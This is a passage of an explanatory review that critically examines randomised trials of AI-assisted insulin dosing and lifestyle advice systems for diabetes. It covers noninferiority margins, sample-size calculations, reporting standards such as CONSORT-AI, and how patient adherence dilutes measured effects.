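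Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the origin of iNCDSS. The model in that paper uses XGBoost, the same tree-based method as GlyTwin's emulator, and learned to predict insulin doses from the records of 3,275 patients. RL-DITR uses reinforcement learning and a much larger set of records. The iNCDSS trial began in October 2021, eight months before the first of the 16 patients in RL-DITR's feasibility trial could have enrolled, so it was not a follow-up to that trial. The iNCDSS results are therefore not evidence that RL-DITR works.

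iNCDSS had its own feasibility study. Chen and colleagues report that 23 inpatients used it for seven days and that their typical daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L (203 to 142 mg/dL). Their abstract describes a study with one group. However, the registry entry with the same number, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System*, describes a randomised trial with 46 participants, in which physicians would choose the doses for half of them. The abstract gives no results for a physician group. Such results would show how much of the fall in glucose happened without the software.

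### The randomised trial of iNCDSS

Ying and colleagues randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in the endocrinology wards of three Chinese hospitals. For 75 of them, iNCDSS recommended the insulin doses and a physician confirmed or changed them. For the other 74, senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. The participants' mean age was 64 and their mean HbA1c was 9.0%.

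The trial lasted five days. All patients wore a CGM, but neither they nor their doctors could use its readings to guide treatment. This kept the measurement of the main outcome, time in range, separate from the dosing decisions.

The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a chosen margin. Ying and colleagues set the margin at 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. They would conclude that iNCDSS was noninferior if the 95% confidence interval for the difference stayed above −6 points.

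| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 181–250 mg/dL | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Mean sensor glucose | 140 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |

The estimated difference in time in range was 2.7 points in favour of iNCDSS, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end was above −6, so the system met the criterion. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that iNCDSS was better than the physicians. In daily terms, the interval runs from 39 minutes less in range with iNCDSS to 115 minutes more.

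Noninferiority depends heavily on the margin. An interval from −5 to −1 would have met the criterion, even though it would show the software was worse. The article gives no clinical reason for the 6-point margin. Results also varied more between patients than the team had planned for, with a standard deviation of about 16 to 17 points instead of 12. With an interval this wide, iNCDSS would have failed the test if its average had been 1 point below the physicians'.

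The trial compared iNCDSS with senior endocrinologists, who should be hard to match. But patients in both groups had standard meals and frequent glucose checks on specialist wards, where several reasonable ways of choosing doses might give similar results. The trial can't show how iNCDSS would compare with a junior doctor on a surgical ward.

No one in either group had a severe low, which Ying and colleagues defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode requiring help. By the calculation above, zero events in 75 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.9% per five-day stay. Other adverse events did not differ significantly between the groups. Subtracting the shares of time in the table from 100% puts both groups close to the recommended maximum of 4% of time below range.

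The iNCDSS trial's result is much more informative than that of RL-DITR's feasibility trial, which had no control group to compare with its 24-point rise in time in range. In the iNCDSS trial, time in range differed by 2.7 points between the iNCDSS group and the group receiving expert care, and that difference could be due to chance.

Few systems have reached a randomised trial. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included seven, five of them in type 1 diabetes. They conclude that current evidence suggests these systems are safe and feasible. But the trials were, as they note, small and short, and so can't rule out rare severe harm.

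The Shanghai team has planned a further trial outside specialist diabetes wards. DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* gives a target of 140 patients and still listed the trial as recruiting in August 2025. The trial excludes people who are severely ill or taking more than a low dose of steroids, including some of the patients whose glucose is hardest to manage in hospital.

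A controlled trial should have stopping rules too. An independent committee can review the results during the trial and stop it if one group has clearly more episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. If the final confidence interval extends below the margin, the developer has not shown noninferiority and should not present the result as evidence of equivalence.

### How many people a trial needs

Five days is too short to measure a change in HbA1c. A trial that uses HbA1c needs to last longer, and its size depends on the smallest difference that the investigators want to be able to detect. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

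people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies between people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

Detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points in HbA1c, with a standard deviation of 0.8, requires about 40 people in each of two groups (2 × 7.84 × 0.64 ÷ 0.25), or 80 in total. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a randomised trial of about this size, with 84 participants. If 15% of participants drop out, each group needs about 48 at the start.

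Halving the difference a trial must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. A wider spread in HbA1c also increases that number. The second column of figures uses a standard deviation of 1.1, the spread among participants entering the iNCDSS trial.

| Difference in HbA1c | People per group, SD 0.8 | People per group, SD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 11 | 19 |
| 0.5 points | 41 | 76 |
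| 0.3 points | 112 | 211 |
| 0.2 points | 251 | 475 |

A trial can be large enough to detect a benefit but too small to establish safety. If none of the 40 people using a system had a severe event during the trial, the true rate over that period could still be as high as 7.2%.

### GlyTwin's validation plan

GlyTwin has not yet been through any step involving patients. Arefeen and colleagues set out three phases of future testing, which only partly overlap with the steps described here.

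| Step | RL-DITR | GlyTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Computer testing | Stored records and a learned patient model | Learned emulator, similar past meals and LoopInsighT1 |
| Clinician review | 15 physicians and expert panels | Phase 1: endocrinologists and nurse practitioners use it on recorded data |
| Silent running | None reported | None planned |
| Feasibility trial | 16 inpatients, no control group | Phase 2: a small pilot under an endocrinologist's supervision |
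| Controlled trial | Recommended by its developers | Phase 3: a period without GlyTwin, then a period with it |

In phase 1, clinicians will assess whether the recommendations are correct and fit into their work. Researchers will also measure whether GlyTwin reduces the predicted risk of high glucose, but any errors in the prediction model will affect that result. The pilot will go ahead only if phase 1 goes well. Arefeen and colleagues do not say what result would prevent it. They should decide this beforehand, for example by ruling out the pilot if a reviewer considers any recommendation likely to cause a severe low.

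A silent period would be especially useful for GlyTwin, because the meal times and total boluses in its data both depend on what happened after the meal began. The silent period would show how well GlyTwin works with only the information available beforehand.

Phase 3 is a larger study that will measure time in range, high and low glucose, and participants' satisfaction. Arefeen and colleagues call it a controlled trial, but they do not mention random assignment. If everyone spends the first period without GlyTwin and the second with it, other changes over time could be mistaken for a benefit of GlyTwin. For example, someone whose first period fell during the December holidays might improve in January by returning to their usual meals. Randomly choosing who uses GlyTwin first, or randomly assigning some people to continue without it, would largely solve this.

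### What the reporting standards ask for

Three sets of guidelines cover different parts of this path. They tell researchers what to report, and are separate from what regulators require.

**DECIDE-AI** covers early studies in which an AI system advises on the care of real patients, such as RL-DITR's feasibility trial. Researchers who follow it report how the system performed on a small scale, whether it was safe and how people used it. How people use it matters because a doctor who misreads the system's output can cause as much harm as a wrong prediction.

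**SPIRIT-AI** covers the protocol, the plan that investigators write before a trial starts. Investigators who follow it describe the AI system and how they will use it, so that readers can later check whether they changed the plan.

**CONSORT-AI** covers the reporting of finished randomised trials. According to RAPS's *CONSORT-AI sets standards for reporting*, researchers should give the algorithm's version, its input and output data, how it fitted into the trial setting, its users' expertise and the rules for acting on its advice. The version matters because a later update could recommend different doses from those in the trial.

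The last two extend SPIRIT and CONSORT, general guidelines that were both updated in 2025, after the AI extensions were published. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* describes plans to align the extensions with the new edition and recommends using the existing versions until then.

Following these standards makes a study easier to judge, but does not make its design stronger. Wang and colleagues completed a CONSORT-AI checklist and identified their software as version 1.0, but their trial had no control group. Ying and colleagues ran a much stronger trial and followed the general CONSORT guideline, but their article does not give a version number for iNCDSS. Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, but the article does not explain what was wrong with the other eight doses, information that could help other hospitals know which mistakes to look for.

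## What randomised trials of dosing advice at home have found

In hospital, patients eat regular meals and a doctor checks each dose the software recommends. At home, people eat what and when they like, and often nobody else sees the advice before they act on it. In randomised trials at home, three systems for type 1 diabetes did not clearly improve glucose control, while a few others did, some of them by a lot.

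Researchers at Imperial College London developed ABC4D (Advanced Bolus Calculator for Diabetes) and tested it on virtual patients, then in a small study without a control group, and finally in a randomised trial, so the early results can be checked against those of the trial.

### ABC4D in simulation

ABC4D is a phone app that uses case-based reasoning, a form of AI that solves a new problem by reusing the solution to a similar earlier one. Each stored case is a type of meal, such as dinner after exercise, with its own carbohydrate ratio. When someone asks for a dose, the app finds the most similar case and uses its ratio in the standard dose formula. The software later checks how glucose changed after the meal and adjusts the ratio.

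Pesl (2016), in *A Personalised and Adaptive Insulin Dosing Decision Support System*, derives one adjustment rule by rearranging the dose formula. For a meal that starts with glucose on target and no earlier insulin still active, it reduces to

new ratio = carbohydrate ÷ (dose taken + extra insulin needed)

The extra insulin is the amount that would have brought the lowest glucose after the meal into the target range, and it is negative if the dose was too large. Suppose someone takes 6 units for 60 grams of carbohydrate and goes low, when 5 units would have been right. The extra insulin is −1 unit, so the new ratio is 60 ÷ (6 − 1) = 12 grams per unit, and the same meal gets 5 units next time. The rule makes this change whether the low came from a wrong ratio or from a long, unrecorded walk.

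The developers ran two simulation studies on the UVA/Padova simulator, each with 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents. After the first, Herrero, Pesl and colleagues wrote that the method could provide "clear superior glycaemic control" compared with existing calculators. The table shows the simulated time in range next to the result of the later randomised trial, *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023). The trial's figures are median changes in time in range between 7 am and 10 pm.

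| | Ordinary calculator | ABC4D | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation, adults | 75.2% | 81.9% | 0.003 |
| First simulation, adolescents | 63.5% | 68.8% | 0.02 |
| Second simulation, adults | 87.2% | 90.1% | 0.5 |
| Second simulation, adolescents | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.16 |
| Randomised trial, adults | +1.9 points | +0.1 points | 0.53 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

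The gains in the first simulation were significant, but the comparison favoured ABC4D. The virtual patients started with poor settings, and the ordinary calculator never changed them, whereas in real life people and their clinics eventually would. The researchers also made insulin sensitivity vary with time of day and exercise, the two factors ABC4D used to distinguish cases. When they adjusted the carbohydrate ratio without separate cases, time in range for the virtual adults ended at 71.8%, slightly below where it began. The separate cases therefore helped, but in a simulation that contained the kind of variation they were designed for.

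The second simulation tested the adjustment rule given above, which the app also used in the first home study. The rule clearly reduced hypoglycaemia, with time below range at 0.4% instead of 2.7% in the virtual adults and 1.3% instead of 7.1% in the virtual adolescents. The differences in time in range, which was the main outcome of the randomised trial, could have been due to chance.

### ABC4D in people

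Ten adults with type 1 diabetes then used ABC4D at home for six weeks in a study by Reddy, Pesl and colleagues, *Clinical safety and feasibility of the Advanced Bolus Calculator*. The median number of lows in the six hours after meals fell from 4.5 in the first week to 2.0 in the last (p = 0.1), and participants needed less sugar to treat lows after meals. Neither change was statistically significant.

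Reddy and colleagues call the results encouraging but rightly draw no conclusion about efficacy. The first week's figures covered 182 meals and the last week's 150, partly because the team left out a participant who had flu, so there were fewer opportunities for a low after a meal. The team had also reviewed everyone's insulin settings before the study and saw participants every week during it. Meeting a diabetes team weekly for six weeks may well reduce lows whichever calculator people use.

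The randomised crossover trial enrolled 37 adults who injected their insulin. Their median HbA1c at the start was 7.7%. Participants used ABC4D and an ordinary calculator for 12 weeks each, in random order, with a six-week break between. Among the 33 people analysed, daytime time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points (about a minute a day) with ABC4D and by 1.9 points (about 17 minutes) with the ordinary calculator.

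A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit, so it matters how large a benefit the data leave room for. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The middle half of the changes spanned 6.6 points with ABC4D and 13.9 points with the ordinary calculator. For data that follow a bell curve, dividing by 1.35 turns these spans into standard deviations of about 4.9 and 10.3. If each person's two changes were unrelated, then

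standard error of the difference = √(4.9² + 10.3²) ÷ √33 ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 points worse with ABC4D to about 2 points better. These limits are approximate because the calculation treats medians as means. Even so, gains of 5 to 7 points, as in the first simulation, look unlikely for people like these.

The article concludes that ABC4D provided the same level of glucose control as the ordinary calculator. A p-value of 0.53 can't establish that, because a small trial will often fail to find a difference that exists. The trial would need a noninferiority margin, like the one in the iNCDSS trial. The registry entry in MedPath's *Clinical Assessment of a Novel Advanced Bolus Calculator for Type 1 Diabetes* states noninferiority as the hypothesis, but the trial's abstract gives no margin or interval. Based on the rough interval above, ABC4D would not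 meet a noninferiority margin of 5 points. The aim had also become more modest, since Reddy and colleagues had planned a trial to test whether ABC4D was superior.

Several factors could explain why the simulated gains did not appear in the trial. Virtual patients take every dose, whereas people in the trial accepted fewer meal doses from ABC4D than from the ordinary calculator. Real meals are also less repeatable than simulated ones. Pesl shows two breakfasts that one person ate in the same week, with the same recorded carbohydrate and insulin. Glucose rose much later after one of them, probably because the food was different. If software revises a ratio after one such breakfast, the new ratio may be wrong for the next.

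### PEPPER and InControl Advice

PEPPER, a system developed with European Commission funding, also uses case-based reasoning to adjust meal doses. Its safety system warns of predicted low blood glucose, suggests carbohydrate to eat, limits the size of boluses and can suspend an insulin pump. *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system* reports a trial at several centres in which adults with type 1 diabetes used PEPPER and a standard bolus calculator for 12 weeks each. The trial was open-label, meaning that participants and staff knew which system each person was using. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, put the number of participants at 54, while Rodrigues and colleagues put it at 50.

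Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the standard calculator (p = 0.27). HbA1c and time below range did not differ significantly either. Rodrigues and colleagues note that the trial ended early because a device was discontinued and that many participants dropped out.

PEPPER's result is much less conclusive than ABC4D's. The difference of 4.1 points is nearly an hour a day, which would be a worthwhile improvement. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.7 points and a confidence interval from roughly 3 points worse to 11 points better, so the trial can't rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit.

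A 12-week parallel trial, in which each person receives only one of the treatments, tested InControl Advice in 80 adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin. Kobayati and colleagues report that the trial showed no improvement in glucose control. It was one of the larger trials of its kind, so its result is less likely to be due to a small sample than the results of the two crossover trials.

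An earlier review, *Adaptive bolus calculators for people with type 1 diabetes* by Unsworth, Avari and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about the approach as a whole. Its search, which ran up to October 2022, found six studies that were too different to combine. Overall, they did not show a significant improvement in glucose control.

### The McGill trial

The clearest positive result in type 1 diabetes comes from McGill University in Montreal. Kobayati and colleagues randomised 84 adults who injected their insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Everyone used the same phone app to calculate doses and the same type of glucose sensor. For half, an algorithm also revised the app's settings weekly. The others kept their own settings, which they or their doctors could change at any time.

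The algorithm fits a physiological model to the past week's glucose, insulin and meals, and estimates which settings would have worked best that week. It then blends those settings with the current ones, giving the new estimate more weight when the model fits the data well and the estimate is precise. One unusual week should therefore not change the doses much. A member of the clinical team had to approve any setting that differed by more than 30% from its starting value or from the last value a clinician had approved before it could be used. The team reviewed 50 such changes and approved them all.

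After 12 weeks, mean HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the algorithm and 8.5% without it. The estimated effect was a reduction of 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75), so the true effect could be negligible or clinically important.

The algorithm may have been especially useful in preventing deterioration. HbA1c rose by at least half a point in 21% of the control group but only 2% of the algorithm group. It fell by at least that much in 31% of the control group and 52% of the algorithm group. Kobayati and colleagues chose these comparisons after the trial and made many of them, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

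The improvement did not appear in the glucose sensor data, where time in range, time below range and time above range did not differ between the groups over the 12 weeks. This is odd, because an HbA1c difference of 0.4 points corresponds to a difference of about 11 mg/dL in average glucose, which should be visible in weeks of sensor data.

Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference in the sensor results because glucose varies so much in people who inject insulin. They also used a first-generation FreeStyle Libre, which is less accurate than newer sensors. In the eight participants who also wore a Dexcom sensor and shared the data, the Libre gave more low readings and fewer high ones. But both groups wore the Libre, so a consistent error would affect them about equally. It could add noise but would not by itself hide a difference between the groups.

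Two features of the analysis may matter more. The trial had no period of sensor wear before randomisation, so the analysis could not adjust for initial differences in time in range, although it did so for HbA1c. The sensor results also covered all 12 weeks, including the early ones, when the algorithm had made few changes, whereas HbA1c at the end of the trial gives more weight to recent weeks. Neither explanation is proven, and the HbA1c result would be more convincing if the sensor results had matched it.

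### Larger gains, and a comparison with specialists

The University of Virginia's 2026 titration trial found a much larger effect, measured as time in range. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the system and from 50.2% to 55.3% in the comparison group. The gain was 16 points larger with the system, or nearly four hours a day.

A voice assistant for type 2 diabetes also had a large effect, although its dosing method was simple. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an eight-week trial of 39 adults who needed to start or adjust a once-daily basal insulin. Some reported their fasting glucose to an app on Amazon's Alexa, which changed the dose by rules that clinicians had approved. The others recorded their readings online, and their usual clinicians managed the dose.

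| | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Reached glucose target | 81.3% | 25.0% |

The software only had to apply ordinary rules every few days, not find better doses than a doctor would, because the clinics were changing doses less than once a month. The result shows how much people can lose by waiting for an appointment, but it provides little evidence on whether a more sophisticated algorithm would do better than simple rules. The trial was also small and relied on self-reported glucose readings.

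Advisor Pro proposes new insulin settings for a clinician to approve. A randomised trial compared it with specialist physicians, a far more demanding comparison, and found it noninferior. The software would be useful for giving people specialist-level adjustments when specialists are scarce, or for giving them more often, but the result does not mean that it improves on good care.

The benefit a trial reports depends on the care the control group receives, so the same advice can produce different results in different trials. If software lowers HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points and usual care lowers it by 0.1, the trial will report a benefit of 0.4. If the control group is treated by specialists who also lower it by 0.5, the trial will report no benefit over specialist care.

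### What the 2026 systematic review adds

Rodrigues and colleagues judged only one of the seven trials they assessed, the hospital trial of iNCDSS, to be at low risk of bias. They had some concerns about the other six, including all three trials of dosing advice at home: ABC4D, PEPPER and the voice assistant. Their reasons included poor reporting of the randomisation method, participants who departed from the advice, and missing data. They also rated the crossover trials with a standard tool that does not check whether effects from the first period carried over into the second.

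The remaining three trials tested automated insulin delivery, in 6, 15 and 25 adults. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that more automated systems tended to do better than those that depend on people accepting advice. That is plausible, but these three trials are thin support for it:

- In the trial with six people, average glucose was 7 mg/dL lower with the new system than with their usual automated pumps, but the researchers did no statistical tests.
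- In the trial with 15 people, a neural network imitated an existing algorithm and achieved almost the same time in range, 86.1% compared with 87.3%.
- In the trial with 25 people, a system that detected exercise automatically had a time in range of 71.2%, compared with 75.5% for one that asked the user to confirm it.

The last two trials compared one automated system with another, so they can't show whether automation is better than advice.

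The review also omits the McGill trial and InControl Advice from its seven trials, although they are some of the most relevant evidence and its definition of AI covers adaptive algorithms and predictive models that support dosing decisions. It therefore relies on ABC4D and PEPPER alone for its finding that advice systems for type 1 diabetes did not significantly improve time in range. Adding the McGill trial would not change that finding, because the trial's sensor results showed no difference, but it would add a significant improvement in HbA1c.

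The trials provide only limited evidence of safety. Nobody in either group of the McGill trial had severe hypoglycaemia, although at the rate given earlier for type 1 diabetes, seven or eight episodes would be expected in the roughly 19 patient-years contributed by its 84 participants. This suggests that the participants were at lower risk than most people with type 1 diabetes. The trial excluded anyone who had had a severe episode in the previous month, and Kobayati and colleagues think the people who joined may have been more motivated than those who declined. The system could be riskier for people who have frequent severe episodes.

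### Why some trials found a benefit and others did not

The trials disagree partly because they used different main outcomes. McGill's trial counts as positive because its main outcome was HbA1c. It found no significant benefit in time in range, and neither did the ABC4D and PEPPER trials, which used that as their main outcome. Of these four trials, only Virginia's found a significant benefit in time in range.

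People used each system for 12 weeks in all four of those trials, so duration does not explain why McGill's system lowered HbA1c and the others showed no benefit. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether a benefit lasts.

Sample size does not fully explain the results either, since InControl Advice had nearly as many participants as the McGill trial. The crossover trials were smaller, but they partly made up for that by comparing each participant with themselves. Kobayati and colleagues estimate that a crossover design would have given their trial about four times the statistical power.

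They decided against a crossover design because the new system's benefits might continue after people stopped using it. If an algorithm finds that someone needs 20% less basal insulin, it would be unethical to restore the old dose for the second half of the trial. People may also remember what they learned. Either effect would improve results with the ordinary calculator for those who used it second, making the new system look less useful than it was. This could have happened in the ABC4D and PEPPER trials, but not in the InControl Advice trial, where nobody switched.

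ABC4D, PEPPER and McGill's system were each compared with a bolus calculator that did not adapt, so the comparison treatment can't explain why only McGill's system lowered HbA1c. The voice assistant was compared with care from clinics that rarely changed doses, which probably explains much of its success.

The McGill trial was open-label, and knowing which treatment they are on can make people try harder, but the PEPPER trial was also open-label and found no significant benefit. Both groups in the McGill trial used the app for about the same number of meal doses a day (2.7 and 2.5), so there is no sign that the algorithm's users were much more engaged. They may still have eaten more carefully or reported more to the researchers. The algorithm group reported 12 respiratory infections, including Covid, and the control group reported three. A dosing app is unlikely to cause infections, so the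 difference is probably due to chance or reporting.

This leaves two main possible explanations, the participants' starting glucose and the algorithm itself. McGill's participants started with a mean HbA1c of 8.6%, compared with a median of 7.7% in the ABC4D trial, so they had more room to improve. Kobayati and colleagues think this probably contributed to their result. The Virginia trial fits the same pattern, since its participants started with only 54% time in range. PEPPER fits it less well. Its participants were in range just 58.4% of the time with the standard calculator, well below the 70% goal, but any gain was too small or too variable to detect.

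The algorithms also differ in which doses they adjust. McGill's adjusts basal and mealtime insulin, while ABC4D adjusts only the mealtime dose and assumes the basal dose is already right. Suppose someone's basal dose is too high, and their glucose drifts down by 40 mg/dL every afternoon. ABC4D would respond to the lows after lunch by reducing the lunchtime bolus. The person would then run high after a large lunch and could still go low on a day when they skipped lunch. An algorithm that also adjusts the basal dose could correct the cause. In the McGill trial, the basal dose changed by more than 20% for 36% of the people with the algorithm and 5% of those without it, so wrong basal doses may have been common.

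The existing trials can't separate these two explanations, because the McGill and ABC4D trials differed in both respects. One trial could recruit people with high and moderate HbA1c, randomise each group separately to the same algorithm or an ordinary calculator, and compare the benefit between the groups. Another could randomise similar people to an algorithm that adjusts only meal doses or one that also adjusts basal insulin.

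The first design needs about four times as many people as a simple trial. By the earlier calculation, about 80 people are enough to detect an HbA1c benefit of 0.5 points. To detect that the benefit is 0.5 points larger in one half of the participants than in the other, a trial has to estimate the benefit in each half and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate has twice the variance because it comes from half as many people, and subtracting them doubles the variance again, so the trial needs about 320 people. That is nearly four times the size of the McGill trial, which took three and a half years to complete.

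## How patient adherence changes the effect

Patients can benefit from a recommendation only if they act on it. Adherence has four parts: starting to use the system, continuing to use it, accepting a recommendation and carrying it out correctly. A patient can do well on some parts and badly on others, for example by opening an app every day and accepting every dose but miscounting the carbohydrate in most meals.

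### Starting, continuing, accepting and carrying out

| Part of adherence | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Share of people offered the system who use it at least once | People who try it once and stop |
| Continuing | Days of use, or dropout from a trial | People who open the app but ignore its advice |
| Accepting | Software log of recommended and confirmed doses | Doses that people confirm but never inject |
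| Carrying out | Independent check of food or insulin, such as a dietitian's count or a pen that records doses | Anything outside the few days that such checks usually cover |

Simulations usually assume all four are perfect. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called ABBA on 202 virtual adults. ABBA recommends basal and bolus doses to people who inject insulin, and improved time in range compared with a standard calculator. The virtual adults sometimes miscounted carbohydrate, but they took every dose ABBA recommended. GlyTwin's tests also left out adherence.

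### How missed advice dilutes an effect

If people who follow the advice all gain about the same amount and everyone else gains nothing, then

average effect = effect in those who follow × share who follow

Suppose a system lowers HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points in people who follow it. If only half of patients follow it, the average reduction is 0.25 points. Halving adherence therefore halves the difference a trial must detect, which roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula with a standard deviation of 0.8.

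| Share who follow | Average fall in HbA1c | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 points | 41 |
| 80% | 0.40 points | 63 |
| 60% | 0.30 points | 112 |
| 50% | 0.25 points | 161 |
| 25% | 0.125 points | 643 |

ABC4D, the adaptive bolus calculator from Imperial College London, did no better than an ordinary one, and one possible reason is that participants followed its recommendations less closely. They accepted a median of 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's (p = 0.009). When using ABC4D, they also cut doses further below the recommended amount. *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* suggests that this made ABC4D less effective.

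The formula suggests that low acceptance was not the main problem. By the rough confidence interval given earlier, ABC4D's true benefit could be as large as about 2 points of time in range. If all of that came from the 78.7% of doses that people accepted, full acceptance would raise it to 2 ÷ 0.787, or about 2.5 points, still well below the 5 to 7 predicted in the first simulation. This estimate would be too low if people mostly rejected the doses that would have helped them most. They may also have rejected doses because the advice was poor, in which case low acceptance was a result of the problem.

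### Why trials count people who did not follow the advice

An intention-to-treat analysis includes all participants in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the advice. It estimates the effect of offering the system, which is what a clinic needs to know before offering it to its own patients. It also keeps the groups comparable, because participants were assigned at random.

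Leaving people who stop using a system out of the analysis can make the system look much better. In *Comparison of three insulin bolus calculators to increase time in range*, Montanari, Gabbay and Dib (2022) randomised 168 adults with type 1 diabetes at a public clinic in Brazil to use either COMBO, a calculator built into a glucose meter, or GLIC, a phone app. Over 24 weeks, 49 of the 82 people assigned to COMBO and 43 of the 86 assigned to GLIC dropped out.

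Among those who stayed, HbA1c fell by 1.08 points with COMBO and 0.64 with GLIC. If HbA1c did not change in those who left, the average falls across everyone randomised were only 0.43 and 0.32 points. Even these falls may not be due to the calculators, because participants also received diabetes education and newly calculated doses. The study's third group was not randomised and consisted of people who already used insulin pumps and had lower HbA1c at the start.

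Comparing people who follow advice with people who don't is also misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose 200 people receive an app that has no effect. Half are highly motivated, and 50% of them will lose weight with or without it. Of the other half, 20% will. If 80 of the motivated people and 20 of the others use the app often, the results are:

- **Frequent users:** 40 + 4 = 44 of 100 lose weight.
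- **Infrequent users:** 10 + 16 = 26 of 100 lose weight.

The odds of losing weight are 2.2 times as high among frequent users, although the app did nothing.

A randomised trial allows a fairer estimate of the effect in patients who follow the advice. Researchers can divide the difference between the whole groups by the share of patients offered the advice who followed it, which corrects for the dilution caused by those who didn't. If the difference is 0.25 points and half followed the advice, the implied effect in the followers is 0.5 points. The margin of error also doubles, so the calculation does not make up for a small trial. The method assumes that being offered the advice has no effect on people who ignore it.

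### Lifestyle advice

Advice about food and exercise is usually harder to follow than advice about insulin doses. Taking 6 units instead of 5 takes no extra effort, but walking for half an hour every day takes time and effort for months.

The largest trial of AI lifestyle advice described here involved people with prediabetes, whose glucose is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomised 368 adults to an app or a remote programme led by human coaches. The app, Sweetch, uses reinforcement learning to choose the messages it sends about activity, weight and diet. To meet the main target after a year, participants had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5% throughout and achieve at least one of the following:

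- lose 5% of their weight
- lose 4% and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points

| | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 171 of 183 (93.4%) | 153 of 185 (82.7%) |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the target, everyone assigned | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |

The AI programme was noninferior to human coaching because the confidence limit, 8.2 percentage points worse, was within the chosen margin of 15. That margin is wide when only about 32% of people succeed with a human coach, since a programme about 15 points worse would succeed with 17%, or roughly half as many.

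The researchers gave people no encouragement after referring them to the programmes, so the figures for starting and completing are closer to ordinary life than those in most trials. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes getting started as often the greatest barrier, partly because sessions are hard to schedule. The AI group started after a median of 11 days, compared with 26 for the human-led group, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*.

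More people started and completed the AI programme than the coached one, but no more of them met the target. Assuming that everyone who met the target had started their programme, the success rate among starters was 34% with the app and 39% with a coach. People who waited nearly four weeks for a coach may have been more determined, so this difference does not show that coaching works better.

The trial also gave every participant a programme, so it can't show how many would have met the target without one. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that in Alive-PD, an earlier trial of automated lifestyle advice, HbA1c fell over six months by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 with usual care. The fall with usual care was almost enough to meet the Sweetch trial's 0.2-point target.

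*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) examined how 151 people in the AI group used the app. They opened it on a median of 98 days out of about 330, and less often as the year went on. The odds of meeting the target were 2.59 times as high in the most frequent third of users as in the least frequent third (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01). This odds ratio is close to the 2.2 in the example of an app with no effect.

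Lalani and colleagues warn against treating this link as causal. Frequent users were older and had a lower body mass index at the start, and they may have been more motivated. Some may have used the app more because they were already losing weight. Opening the app is also an imperfect measure of adherence, since someone can read a message on a locked phone and go for a walk without opening the app.

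Of the 128 people who answered a survey, 60 agreed that weight tracking had helped them, while 37 agreed that the programme's AI-generated messages had helped and 39 disagreed. EMJ reports that 46.5% of the AI group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the automated programme. People may therefore use a convenient system more even if they don't like it more.

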